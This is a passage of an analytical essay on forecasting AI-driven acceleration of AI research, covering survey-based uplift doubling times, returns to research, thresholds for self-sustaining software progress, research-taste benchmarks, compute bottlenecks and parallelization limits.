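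The doubling time implied by Anthropic's figures depends heavily on how much the overstatement grew. The reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3 between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a 12-fold increase in seven months, or a doubling every two months. If the overstatement quadrupled over the same period, the true gain only tripled, doubling every 4.4 months. A 4.5-fold increase in overstatement would bring the doubling time to Kokotajlo's five months (own arithmetic).

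The AI Futures Project makes a different correction. Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend of Anthropic's capability index, so the seven months contained more than seven months of normal progress. The project uses the date at which the old trend would have reached the model's level, and gets a doubling time of about 3.5 months. This is sensible if Mythos was a single jump, as Anthropic concluded when Mythos 5 was no further above the trend. If progress has instead been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, as METR found, the gain would double about every two months for as long as that pace lasts. In both cases 1/v is about 1.1, faster than anything in Kwa's range (own arithmetic).

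A more likely explanation is that k rose. The surveys asked different numbers of people, chosen in different ways, and the comparison is between a median and a geometric mean. The difference in averages matters little, because using the geometric mean of the six estimates for Sonnet 4.5, which is 1.35x, would lengthen the doubling time only from 2.0 to 2.3 months (own arithmetic). The difference in samples may matter more. When Anthropic surveyed only heavy users about Opus 4.5, their mean estimate was above 3x and their median was 2x. A broader sample gave a mean of 2.5x for the newer Opus 4.6, with the same median.

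People have also changed what they use AI for. METR thinks that speed and value were probably close together in its early-2025 trial, because developers did not seem to choose different tasks when they had AI. By spring 2026, METR's respondents reported a median of 3x for speed and medians of 1.4x to 2x for value, so the gain in speed was two to five times the gain in value. If Anthropic's staff answered in terms of speed throughout and changed their habits as much as METR's respondents, k would have risen two- to fivefold for that reason alone. After the correction for Mythos being above trend, a twofold rise is enough to turn 3.5 months into five (own arithmetic). Kokotajlo's median therefore looks reasonable, although he reached it partly by deferring to Greenblatt and Lifland, who thought the doubling time was longer than the surveys suggested.

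Respondents to METR's survey answered one question for three dates, with medians of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubled about every seven months over the year they recalled, but their forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months (own arithmetic). That is slower than the slow end of Kwa's range. Either respondents expect the gains to level off, or they don't think in terms of exponential growth. The recalled growth is better evidence than the forecast, but memory is unreliable. If the multiplier in March 2025 was really 1.1x, the gain doubled every 3.6 months (own arithmetic).

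The assumption of a constant k is most doubtful for small gains like these. In the 2025 trial, the true gain was negative and the reported gain was positive, which no positive k can produce. The error looks more like a multiplier on uplift itself, since developers reported about 1.5 times their true uplift. Even if constant, such a multiplier would not cancel out of the doubling time. If true uplift rose from 1.2x to 1.4x, people would report a rise from 1.8x to 2.1x, and the doubling time would look more than twice as long as it was (own arithmetic). Once uplift is well above 2x, subtracting 1 makes less difference, so the two kinds of error have more similar effects.

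Repeated trials have the opposite problem and make progress look slower than it is. As AI improves, developers become less willing to work without it and withhold more of the tasks where it helps most, so each repetition underestimates the speedup by more. The true doubling time may therefore lie between the estimates from surveys that measure speed and those from trials that let developers opt out or withhold tasks, though nobody has yet repeated both with the same people.

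Forecasters can tell the runs apart even if k is not perfectly stable. The gain doubles about every 5 months at the fast end of Kwa's range and every 14 months at the slow end. The table shows how long the difference in growth takes to exceed a given change in k, whatever the initial uplift (own arithmetic).

| Change in k between readings, up to a factor of | Runs separate after about |
|---|---|
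| 1.5 | 4 months |
| 2 | 8 months |
| 3 | 12 months |

Measuring the level of uplift to within a factor of two took 11 months to separate similar runs, and worked only if the starting share of automated tasks was known. A repeated survey doesn't require knowing that share. Anthropic's surveys already cover seven months, so if Anthropic had asked the same kind of staff the same question throughout, the results might have come close to separating the runs.

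METR recommends that companies ask about value rather than speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work. It also wants to survey the same participants again, which would hold each person's tendency to exaggerate constant and show whether their forecasts for 2027 came true. For trials, METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. It could also assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, or randomise by developer instead of by task. Randomising by developer would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would worsen selection bias in the developers and require more data to detect an effect.

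A fixed-task trial could produce both readings at once by giving some developers a current model, others a model from a year earlier, and a third group no model. Both models would then be tested on the same tasks with developers from the same pool, which leaves less room for k to change. However, developers used to newer models might get less out of the old one than its users did at the time, which would make the gain seem to have grown faster than it did.

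## Returns to research and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Faster engineers bring the next software improvement sooner, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the next one slows it down. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The model starts with one AI, and each AI writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this faster pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency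 would become infinite after eight months, so the pattern must break down before then.

Returns to research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before when returns are above 1, and more time when they are below 1. Progress can still be fast when returns are below 1. With returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software becomes more than 30 times as efficient in the first year.

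### The condition, step by step

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also applies while people still do part of the research. With constant exponents, their growth equation is

S′ = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is again software efficiency, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. R combines human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments. The exponent λ is the penalty for doing research in parallel. Kwa's version includes this penalty in R.

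Suppose software efficiency rises by 1% while the number of people and chips stays the same. Progress accelerates if S′ then rises by more than 1%, because only then does the proportional growth rate, S′/S, go up. The effect on S′ has two parts:

1. Existing software changes how hard the next improvement is. This raises S′ by (1−β)%, which is less than 1%.
2. Better software raises AI capability by c%. Each 1% of capability adds b% to research effort, so effort rises by b × c%, and S′ by λ × b × c%.

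Acceleration therefore requires (1−β) + λbc > 1. Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × b × c > 1

P, which measures the strength of the feedback loop, is the product of the returns to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency.

A loop below the threshold can still produce a large speedup. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate of software, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 1/(1−P). That doubles the rate if P is 0.5 and raises it tenfold if P is 0.9 (own arithmetic). But the growth would fade if staff and chips stopped growing.

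In Kwa's model, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes α × v × f > β, where α is the returns to labour, v the automation velocity and f the automated share. Within his ranges, the left side never exceeds 0.23 and β is never below 0.3 (own arithmetic), so none of his runs can meet the condition. His assumption that the automated share never reaches 100% would not rule out self-sustaining acceleration by itself, so the result also depends on his parameter ranges.

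### Estimating returns from two growth rates

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio can be estimated from growth rates. The growth equation implies that the growth rate of software, g_S, itself changes at a proportional rate of λg_R − βg_S, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If software growth is steady, that expression is zero, and

λ/β = g_S / g_R

Economists call this steady state a balanced growth path. To calculate g_R, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of staff, experiment compute, and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. The weights are right only if companies divide their budgets efficiently.

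The formula assumes steady growth, which seriously limits its ability to tell matched runs apart. In the earlier dispute about β, both runs start with software growing 5x a year and research inputs growing about 2.5x, so the formula gives returns of 1.8 for both, when the true values are 3 and 0.9. After a year, the estimates have only moved to 2.3 and 1.15 (own arithmetic). The formula understates returns when progress is accelerating and overstates them when it is slowing.

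Published estimates of returns to research are mostly near 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Forethought's best guess is higher, at 1 to 4, partly because efficiency estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run.

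Many of these studies counted researchers but not the compute that grew alongside them, so they may credit researchers with progress that came from running more experiments. Forethought lowers its guess for the returns to research to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, a range in which progress could either slow down or accelerate.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff at leading AI companies grows 2x to 3x a year and the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3x. Together, these two assumptions make the returns to research 1.

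They measure capability in ECI points, treating each point as an equal proportional gain. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points (own arithmetic), which makes c about 6.5. They assume that an increase in software efficiency raises capability as much as the same proportional increase in compute. With returns of 1, b must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

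The paper uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, as a baseline with no clear uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers 4x as productive, as staff reported in the Mythos Preview survey, their productivity has risen by an average of 9% per point. P is then about 0.56 (own arithmetic), well below 1.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. The calculation treats a disputed estimate of staff uplift as a gain in all research effort, which also depends on compute. The survey was about a different model from the one whose score the calculation uses. METR's survey medians of 1.4x to 2x would give 2% to 4% per point (own arithmetic).

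A separate method also suggests that b is low. If companies spend efficiently, b equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. The share is unknown, but if it were 10%, b would be 1.5% to 3%, and for b to reach 15%, the share would have to be at least 50% (own arithmetic).

However, an average since February 2025 could understate the current rate if it has risen recently. If the gain from AI doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates, and the ECI rises 15 points a year, coding uplift grows by 5% to 6% per ECI point when uplift is 2x. This rate approaches 11% as uplift becomes very large (own arithmetic). Even 11% is below the 15% threshold, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether that threshold is right.

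The threshold is very sensitive to the growth of software efficiency. The table keeps research effort tripling each year (own arithmetic).

| Annual growth of software efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 5x | 1.5 | 11% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

At any growth rate above about 7x a year, 9% per point would already be enough (own arithmetic). Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that meant a rise from 0.1% to 10% of research spending, research effort would have grown about a fifth faster over those months, and the threshold would be about 18% (own arithmetic).

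In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, and they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which measurements would change its conclusion.

### A calibration with two thresholds

Tadepalli estimates almost the same returns, 1.07, but reaches a less negative conclusion. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of AI labour each chip supplies on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest, and if only capability improves, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

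The efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) come from efficiency growing about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x. Capability returns are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from past AI development.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop over the recent past, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe where growth is heading once AI can do nearly all the tasks. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration now but strong enough later.

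Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, but his estimate of capability returns is less certain than that figure suggests. He derives it from METR's time horizons and task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, the 12-fold rise in horizons between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 would have cut the share of work that only people could do about 26-fold in a year (own arithmetic). A share that started at 90% would have ended below 4%, which is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026.

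If training and running AI become more efficient at the same rate, Kwa's automation velocities imply that capability returns are between 0.6 and 1.7 times efficiency returns (own arithmetic), so either could be the obstacle.

Tadepalli's other main result is more useful for choosing measurements. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether self-sustaining acceleration occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

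### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Efficiency growth is also the input on which published estimates differ most. The figures below come from the studies that Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli draw on.

| What researchers estimated | Annual improvement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Pretraining, small scale and frontier scale | 1.5x and 2.5x |
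| All stages of training | 3.5x or 10x |
| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2x (range 1.5x to 6.8x) |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5x |
| Pretraining gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1x |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Studies of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, miss later improvements such as reinforcement learning. The ECI captures the effect of every stage, so an estimate covering all of training fits the acceleration condition better than the 3x pretraining figure in the paper's calibration. Growth of 3.5x would lower the threshold to about 13%, and growth of 10x would lower it to about 7% (own arithmetic), so 9% would fall short at 3.5x but not at 10x.

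Researchers also can't observe software efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much of a capability gain came from compute and attribute the rest to software, so errors in the compute figures distort the software estimate. If a company's training compute grew in a year by twice the factor outsiders believed, an apparent fivefold software improvement was really 2.5-fold (own arithmetic).

Another method is to find newer models that match an older model's capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method to check estimates from a statistical model. It warns that carelessly extending a fivefold difference between models released a month apart over a full year could produce an apparent improvement of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million-fold (own arithmetic).

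The amount of compute matters too, because some improvements work much better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about 7.9x at small scale, compared with a published estimate of 22,000x over a decade. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

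This could weaken a feedback loop that has to run on fixed chips. If better algorithms pay off only in ever larger training runs, progress would stall soon after compute stopped growing, even with millions of automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found algorithms suited to large runs because their companies kept building larger computers, and that they might look for different ones if compute stopped growing. Historical data can't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period they cover.

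### Why speed is a poor signal

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and explains why it would be hard to see in the pace of progress. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will spread:

R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. The denominator, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. A small improvement leads to a larger one in later development cycles if R_AI is above 1, but its effect dies away if R_AI is below 1.

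The pace of research does not appear in this formula, so progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A company that doubles its research effort progresses faster but also uses up the easier ideas faster. In Burtsev's basic model, these two effects cancel and the reproduction number does not change.

Self-amplification can also begin long before anyone notices. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.1, a development cycle takes six months, and growing difficulty alone would cut research productivity by 63% a year. A small lead would take about 11 years to double, compared with about 16 months if the reproduction number were 2 (own arithmetic). More research effort shortens these times only up to a point, because a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that capability cannot reach infinity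 in finite time unless the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Burtsev simulates four strengths of feedback and compares them with a run that has no feedback. AGI and ASI are fixed points on his capability scale. I calculated the peak reproduction numbers myself from his formula.

| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
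| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The years are illustrative, because Burtsev set the baseline to match expert surveys and has no direct estimates of the feedback parameters. In the weak scenario, the reproduction number barely exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than without feedback. Crossing the threshold is therefore reversible and does not guarantee a visible takeoff.

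Cunningham and colleagues suggest that amplification might be temporary because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software, and those parts may have little room left to improve. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency.

METR's estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If the loop had multiplied the steady growth rate of software by 1.7, P would be only about 0.41 (own arithmetic). Repeated estimates of the research gain per ECI point would be more informative. A rise in that gain from 5% to 10% between model generations would show that the loop was getting stronger, even if a hiring freeze or chip shortage had slowed progress.

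### Testing the loop when chips run short

The speed of AI progress is hard to interpret because the numbers of chips and staff are also growing, so a slowdown in that growth would provide a natural test. The forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* proposes watching whether progress keeps accelerating after chip supply nears its capacity limits. It treats continued acceleration as strong evidence that labour, including AI labour, drove much of the progress.

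The test would work well if outside inputs stopped growing. If software efficiency is growing 5x a year when staff and chips level off, and β and λ both equal 1, then after twelve months growth falls to 2.6x a year with P at 0.56 but rises to 6.8x a year with P at 1.1. Researchers who could measure growth to within a factor of two would be able to tell these cases apart after about eight months (own arithmetic).

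But chip supply can keep growing after its growth rate stops rising. If research inputs were still growing 1.6x a year, software progress would accelerate at first in any run where P was above about 0.7. If they were still tripling each year, a P of 0.32 would be enough (own arithmetic). Continued acceleration would therefore show that the loop was fairly strong, but not that it could sustain itself. Forecasters would need to compare the size of the acceleration with the amount that the remaining input growth could explain.

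Companies could also make the result harder to interpret by moving chips from serving customers to research. The relevant quantity is the compute available to researchers, which outsiders can't infer from chip sales alone.

The test may also come too late. Chip supply is still growing fast, and the post predicts reasonably decisive evidence only by 2030, whereas Kokotajlo's uplift estimates put the Automated Coder in 2028. An earlier but weaker test would compare developers that already have different amounts of compute. If academics with a few chips, or Chinese companies under export restrictions, keep making large contributions, research may need less compute than the leading companies use. However, a leading company may have found the same ideas earlier and kept them secret.

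A slowdown after chips levelled off would count against a software-only takeoff at that level of AI capability, but not against every kind of explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models AI that improves research in other sectors and raises economic output, which pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

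### Whether human research is a guide to AI research

Most estimates of returns to research come from periods when people did nearly all of it. A commenter on the forum post argues that such data reveal little about a software-only takeoff, which would probably depend on AI scaling up some mental resource that humanity can hardly increase at all. This might be the ability to find good designs with very few experiments, or to develop in months a body of theory that would take people 1,000 years. Past returns to hiring researchers would not reveal the effect of such a resource, just as data from before COVID-19 could not show how fast it would spread.

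The post grants that human data may be nearly useless late in a takeoff, but says the first automated researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. If returns to that kind of work are too low, the initial acceleration is less likely to start. The post also says the data will probably improve as AI takes over more of the research.

This reply works for forecasts of the first few years, but it does not answer the commenter's further objection that failure at one level of capability does not rule out success at the next. Low returns to human research should lower the probability of an early software-only takeoff more than the probability of a later one. High returns would not guarantee acceleration either, because AI researchers might run out of good ideas sooner than people do.

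Researchers have begun to measure the returns to research done by AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The AI curve comes from a single run on a narrow task, so it can't establish the returns to AI research in general. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the level of spending at which progress stalls is changing, without relying on human research as a guide.

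## Research taste and experiment compute as early signs of takeoff speed

Two runs of the AI Futures Model can reach the Automated Coder milestone in the same month but superintelligence years apart. The date of that milestone depends mainly on how fast AI gets better at coding. The speed of progress afterwards depends more on research taste and compute for experiments, and changing the settings for these affects the milestone date much less. Kwa's model in the METR note cannot produce two such runs because it treats coding and research taste as one skill.

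*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a wide range of takeoff speeds. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, 26% of runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. The median run took about five years, according to a summary in the comments. Lifland put the chance of a takeoff under three years higher, at 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

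### When better taste is enough

In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a company runs experiments. The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* explains that a researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments to make the same progress. At the extreme, she could work out the next design from experiments that others have already run.

Suppose AI does all the research, while coding ability and compute stay fixed. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The growth equation then becomes

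S′/S ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. This is the general acceleration condition with taste as the only channel, and the AI Futures Project calls the result a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

In Lifland's median run, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his runs, m exceeds β and each doubling is shorter than the last. In 17% of runs, each doubling takes at most 0.7 times as long as the one before. A ratio of 0.7 was the pace in the *AI 2027* takeoff model, and it requires m to be about twice β. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months in the median run and 17 months at the *AI 2027* pace (own arithmetic).

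### Measuring taste before coding is automated

The overall pace of research shows little about AI's research taste until late. In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. If every researcher uses the better of her own judgement and the AI's, an AI that matches the median researcher raises the company's average taste by only 12%. An AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and one that matches the 99.9th-percentile researcher multiplies it by 3.4 (own arithmetic). With Kokotajlo's December settings, AI's taste doesn't match the median researcher's until AI speeds up coding about tenfold.

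Direct tests can detect taste sooner, but forecasters need to know its rate of improvement as well as its level. If effective compute grows 13x a year, taste has to rise by about 1.9 standard deviations a year for m to equal β. In Lifland's median run, it rises by 1.5. At the threshold rate, an AI that starts level with the median researcher would surpass about 97% of researchers a year later, compared with 93% in the median run (own arithmetic). A test with a few dozen human experts could not reliably distinguish those results. At the *AI 2027* pace, taste would rise by 3.9 standard deviations a year, enough to take that AI past the best human within the year, so tests could identify the fastest runs much more easily.

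In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed during the following year. By August 2026, the forecasters had preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero had not yet published the full evaluation, so outsiders could not examine the tasks or find out who the experts were. The results were still more direct evidence than the forecasters had used before, when they relied on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

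Lifland responded by raising his medians for the taste slope, which governs how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and for the top researcher's advantage over the median one. The evaluation also influenced Halstead's settings, while Kokotajlo left his unchanged because his slope was already higher. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying each pair of values to Lifland's December run with everything else unchanged (my calculations, except the first row).

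| Settings | Taste slope | Top researcher's advantage | Each doubling of taste takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7x | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4x | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35x | 8% less time |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | about 4x | about 10% less time |

The three forecasters' medians therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and fairly small changes in either number can move a run across it. Halstead also treats the P-Zero result as a sign that the Automated Coder will arrive sooner, reasoning that if human-level taste is closer than expected, human-level coding probably is too. So forecasters who revise a run's taste may have to match its coding date again.

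The model also extrapolates far beyond any human. If three standard deviations make ideas 3.7 times as valuable, nine make them about 50 times as valuable. A commenter on the December post said they had no idea whether that was true. One of the forecasters replied with a survey of 12 people whose answers roughly fitted the assumed curve, but only within the human range.

### What success on verifiable tasks leaves untested

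Some parts of research have answers a computer can check. *BBQ-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang) gave models hidden mathematical functions to identify by choosing inputs and observing outputs. This requires forming hypotheses and designing informative experiments, and recent models beat the human participants. But in this test the question is already chosen and an experiment takes seconds, while a company choosing its next research programme has to decide which questions are worth months of work and a large share of its chips.

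Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that decision. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where the scores differed clearly and the researchers felt confident. Other researchers agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

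Opus 5 matched experts on P-Zero's checkable tasks but did little better than chance when judging proposals. If models improve more slowly at judging proposals, the P-Zero result overstates how fast AI will get better at directing research. But the evidence for such a gap is weak. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has an error of about 10 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,000 pairs (own arithmetic). Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

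A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers and Fable 5 both had too little opportunity to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research would have worked, and it leaves out the proposals that experts disagree about most, where exceptional taste may be most valuable.

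*TastyBench* ranks papers by how fast they gather citations and asks models to predict the ranking, which avoids the need for expert judgement. Fashionable topics and well-known authors also attract citations, so a model could do well without recognising good research. A better test would have models and researchers rank a company's proposed experiments before anyone runs them, then compare the rankings with the results. The company would also have to run some of the experiments that both models and researchers ranked low, to find any good ideas they had missed.

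### When experiments hold research back

Even excellent ideas may have to wait for chips. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing smaller experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping. With equal weight on labour L and experiment compute C, research effort is

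R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). The table holds compute fixed and compares an elasticity of 2 with one of 0.5 (own arithmetic).

| Labour | Effort, elasticity 2 | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 1x | none |
| 1.5x | 1.24x | 1.20x | 1.03x |
| 2x | 1.46x | 1.33x | 1.09x |
| 4x | 2.3x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 4.3x | 1.8x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 30x | 2.0x | 15x |

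At the start, adding 1% to labour adds about 0.5% to research effort in both cases. The cases differ in how quickly that benefit shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the company runs.

In practice, the difference would probably appear too late to give much warning. Suppose Kokotajlo's 2x coding uplift applied to all research labour and the gain doubled every five months, while each year staff doubled and experiment compute grew 2.6-fold. Research effort in the two cases would differ by a factor of 1.5 after 18 months and a factor of 2 after 23 months. On the same estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive after 21 months (own arithmetic).

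Companies' budgets could separate the cases earlier. After ten months, labour would have doubled relative to compute, but research effort would differ by only 9% between the cases. By then, a company that had started with 50% of its budget in experiment compute and divided the budget efficiently would spend 41% on it if the elasticity were 2, and 67% if it were 0.5 (own arithmetic). Outsiders could use this signal only if companies reported the chips that run experiments separately from those that run AI researchers, and if managers correctly judged which input was scarcer.

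Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from past spending. They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute easily.

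They then allowed for experiments growing along with the models. If researchers have to test ideas on systems nearly as large as the company's best one, the relevant input is the number of experiments of that size the company can run. With this change, the same observations gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

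Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Neither result deserves much weight, because they had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant, which especially weakens the second estimate. Companies also added compute faster than people over that decade, whereas automation would make labour plentiful relative to compute.

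In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find. But the ceiling on research effort can be so high that it hardly matters for years. The AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.155 implies an elasticity of 0.87, which in the equation above would let research effort rise 87-fold on fixed compute (own arithmetic). The forecasters are very uncertain about the speedup from unlimited coding labour, with a 90% range of 2x to 201x. Tadepalli leaves out the compute bottleneck, so his simulations may overstate the chance of self-sustaining acceleration.

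### Limits to working in parallel

More AI researchers don't help if they all do the same work. The AI Futures Model accounts for this by taking roughly the square root of parallel labour, so having 100 times as many AI coders has the same effect as making them 10 times faster, and having a million times as many has the same effect as making them 1,000 times faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such rule can hold without limit, because with today's methods, adding researchers beyond some number would achieve almost nothing.

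Many steps in an experiment depend on earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. AIs doing research can share code and notes instantly, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

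Better coordination tools, such as Anthropic's agent teams, raise the limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual takeoff models still apply. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. All three cases give the same pace of progress until the number of researchers reaches the limit.

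*Does AI speed up research?* reports an early sign of such a limit. As of March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The essay attributes this to poor taste, since the agents find only the easy improvements. Poor coordination could produce a similar result, and forecasters need to know which is the cause because better taste would not remove a coordination limit.

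Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents stop helping is the current limit. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how fast the limit moves, and with a more capable model in the same setup to see how much taste contributes. Companies could do this now, but NanoGPT experiments are short and use little compute, so the limit for full-scale research may be much lower.

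### Retraining time and the length of a cycle

When an AI system discovers a better training method, the company has to train a new model with it before capabilities improve. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model did not account for this delay during takeoff. The forecasters then began simulating the leading model's training run, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

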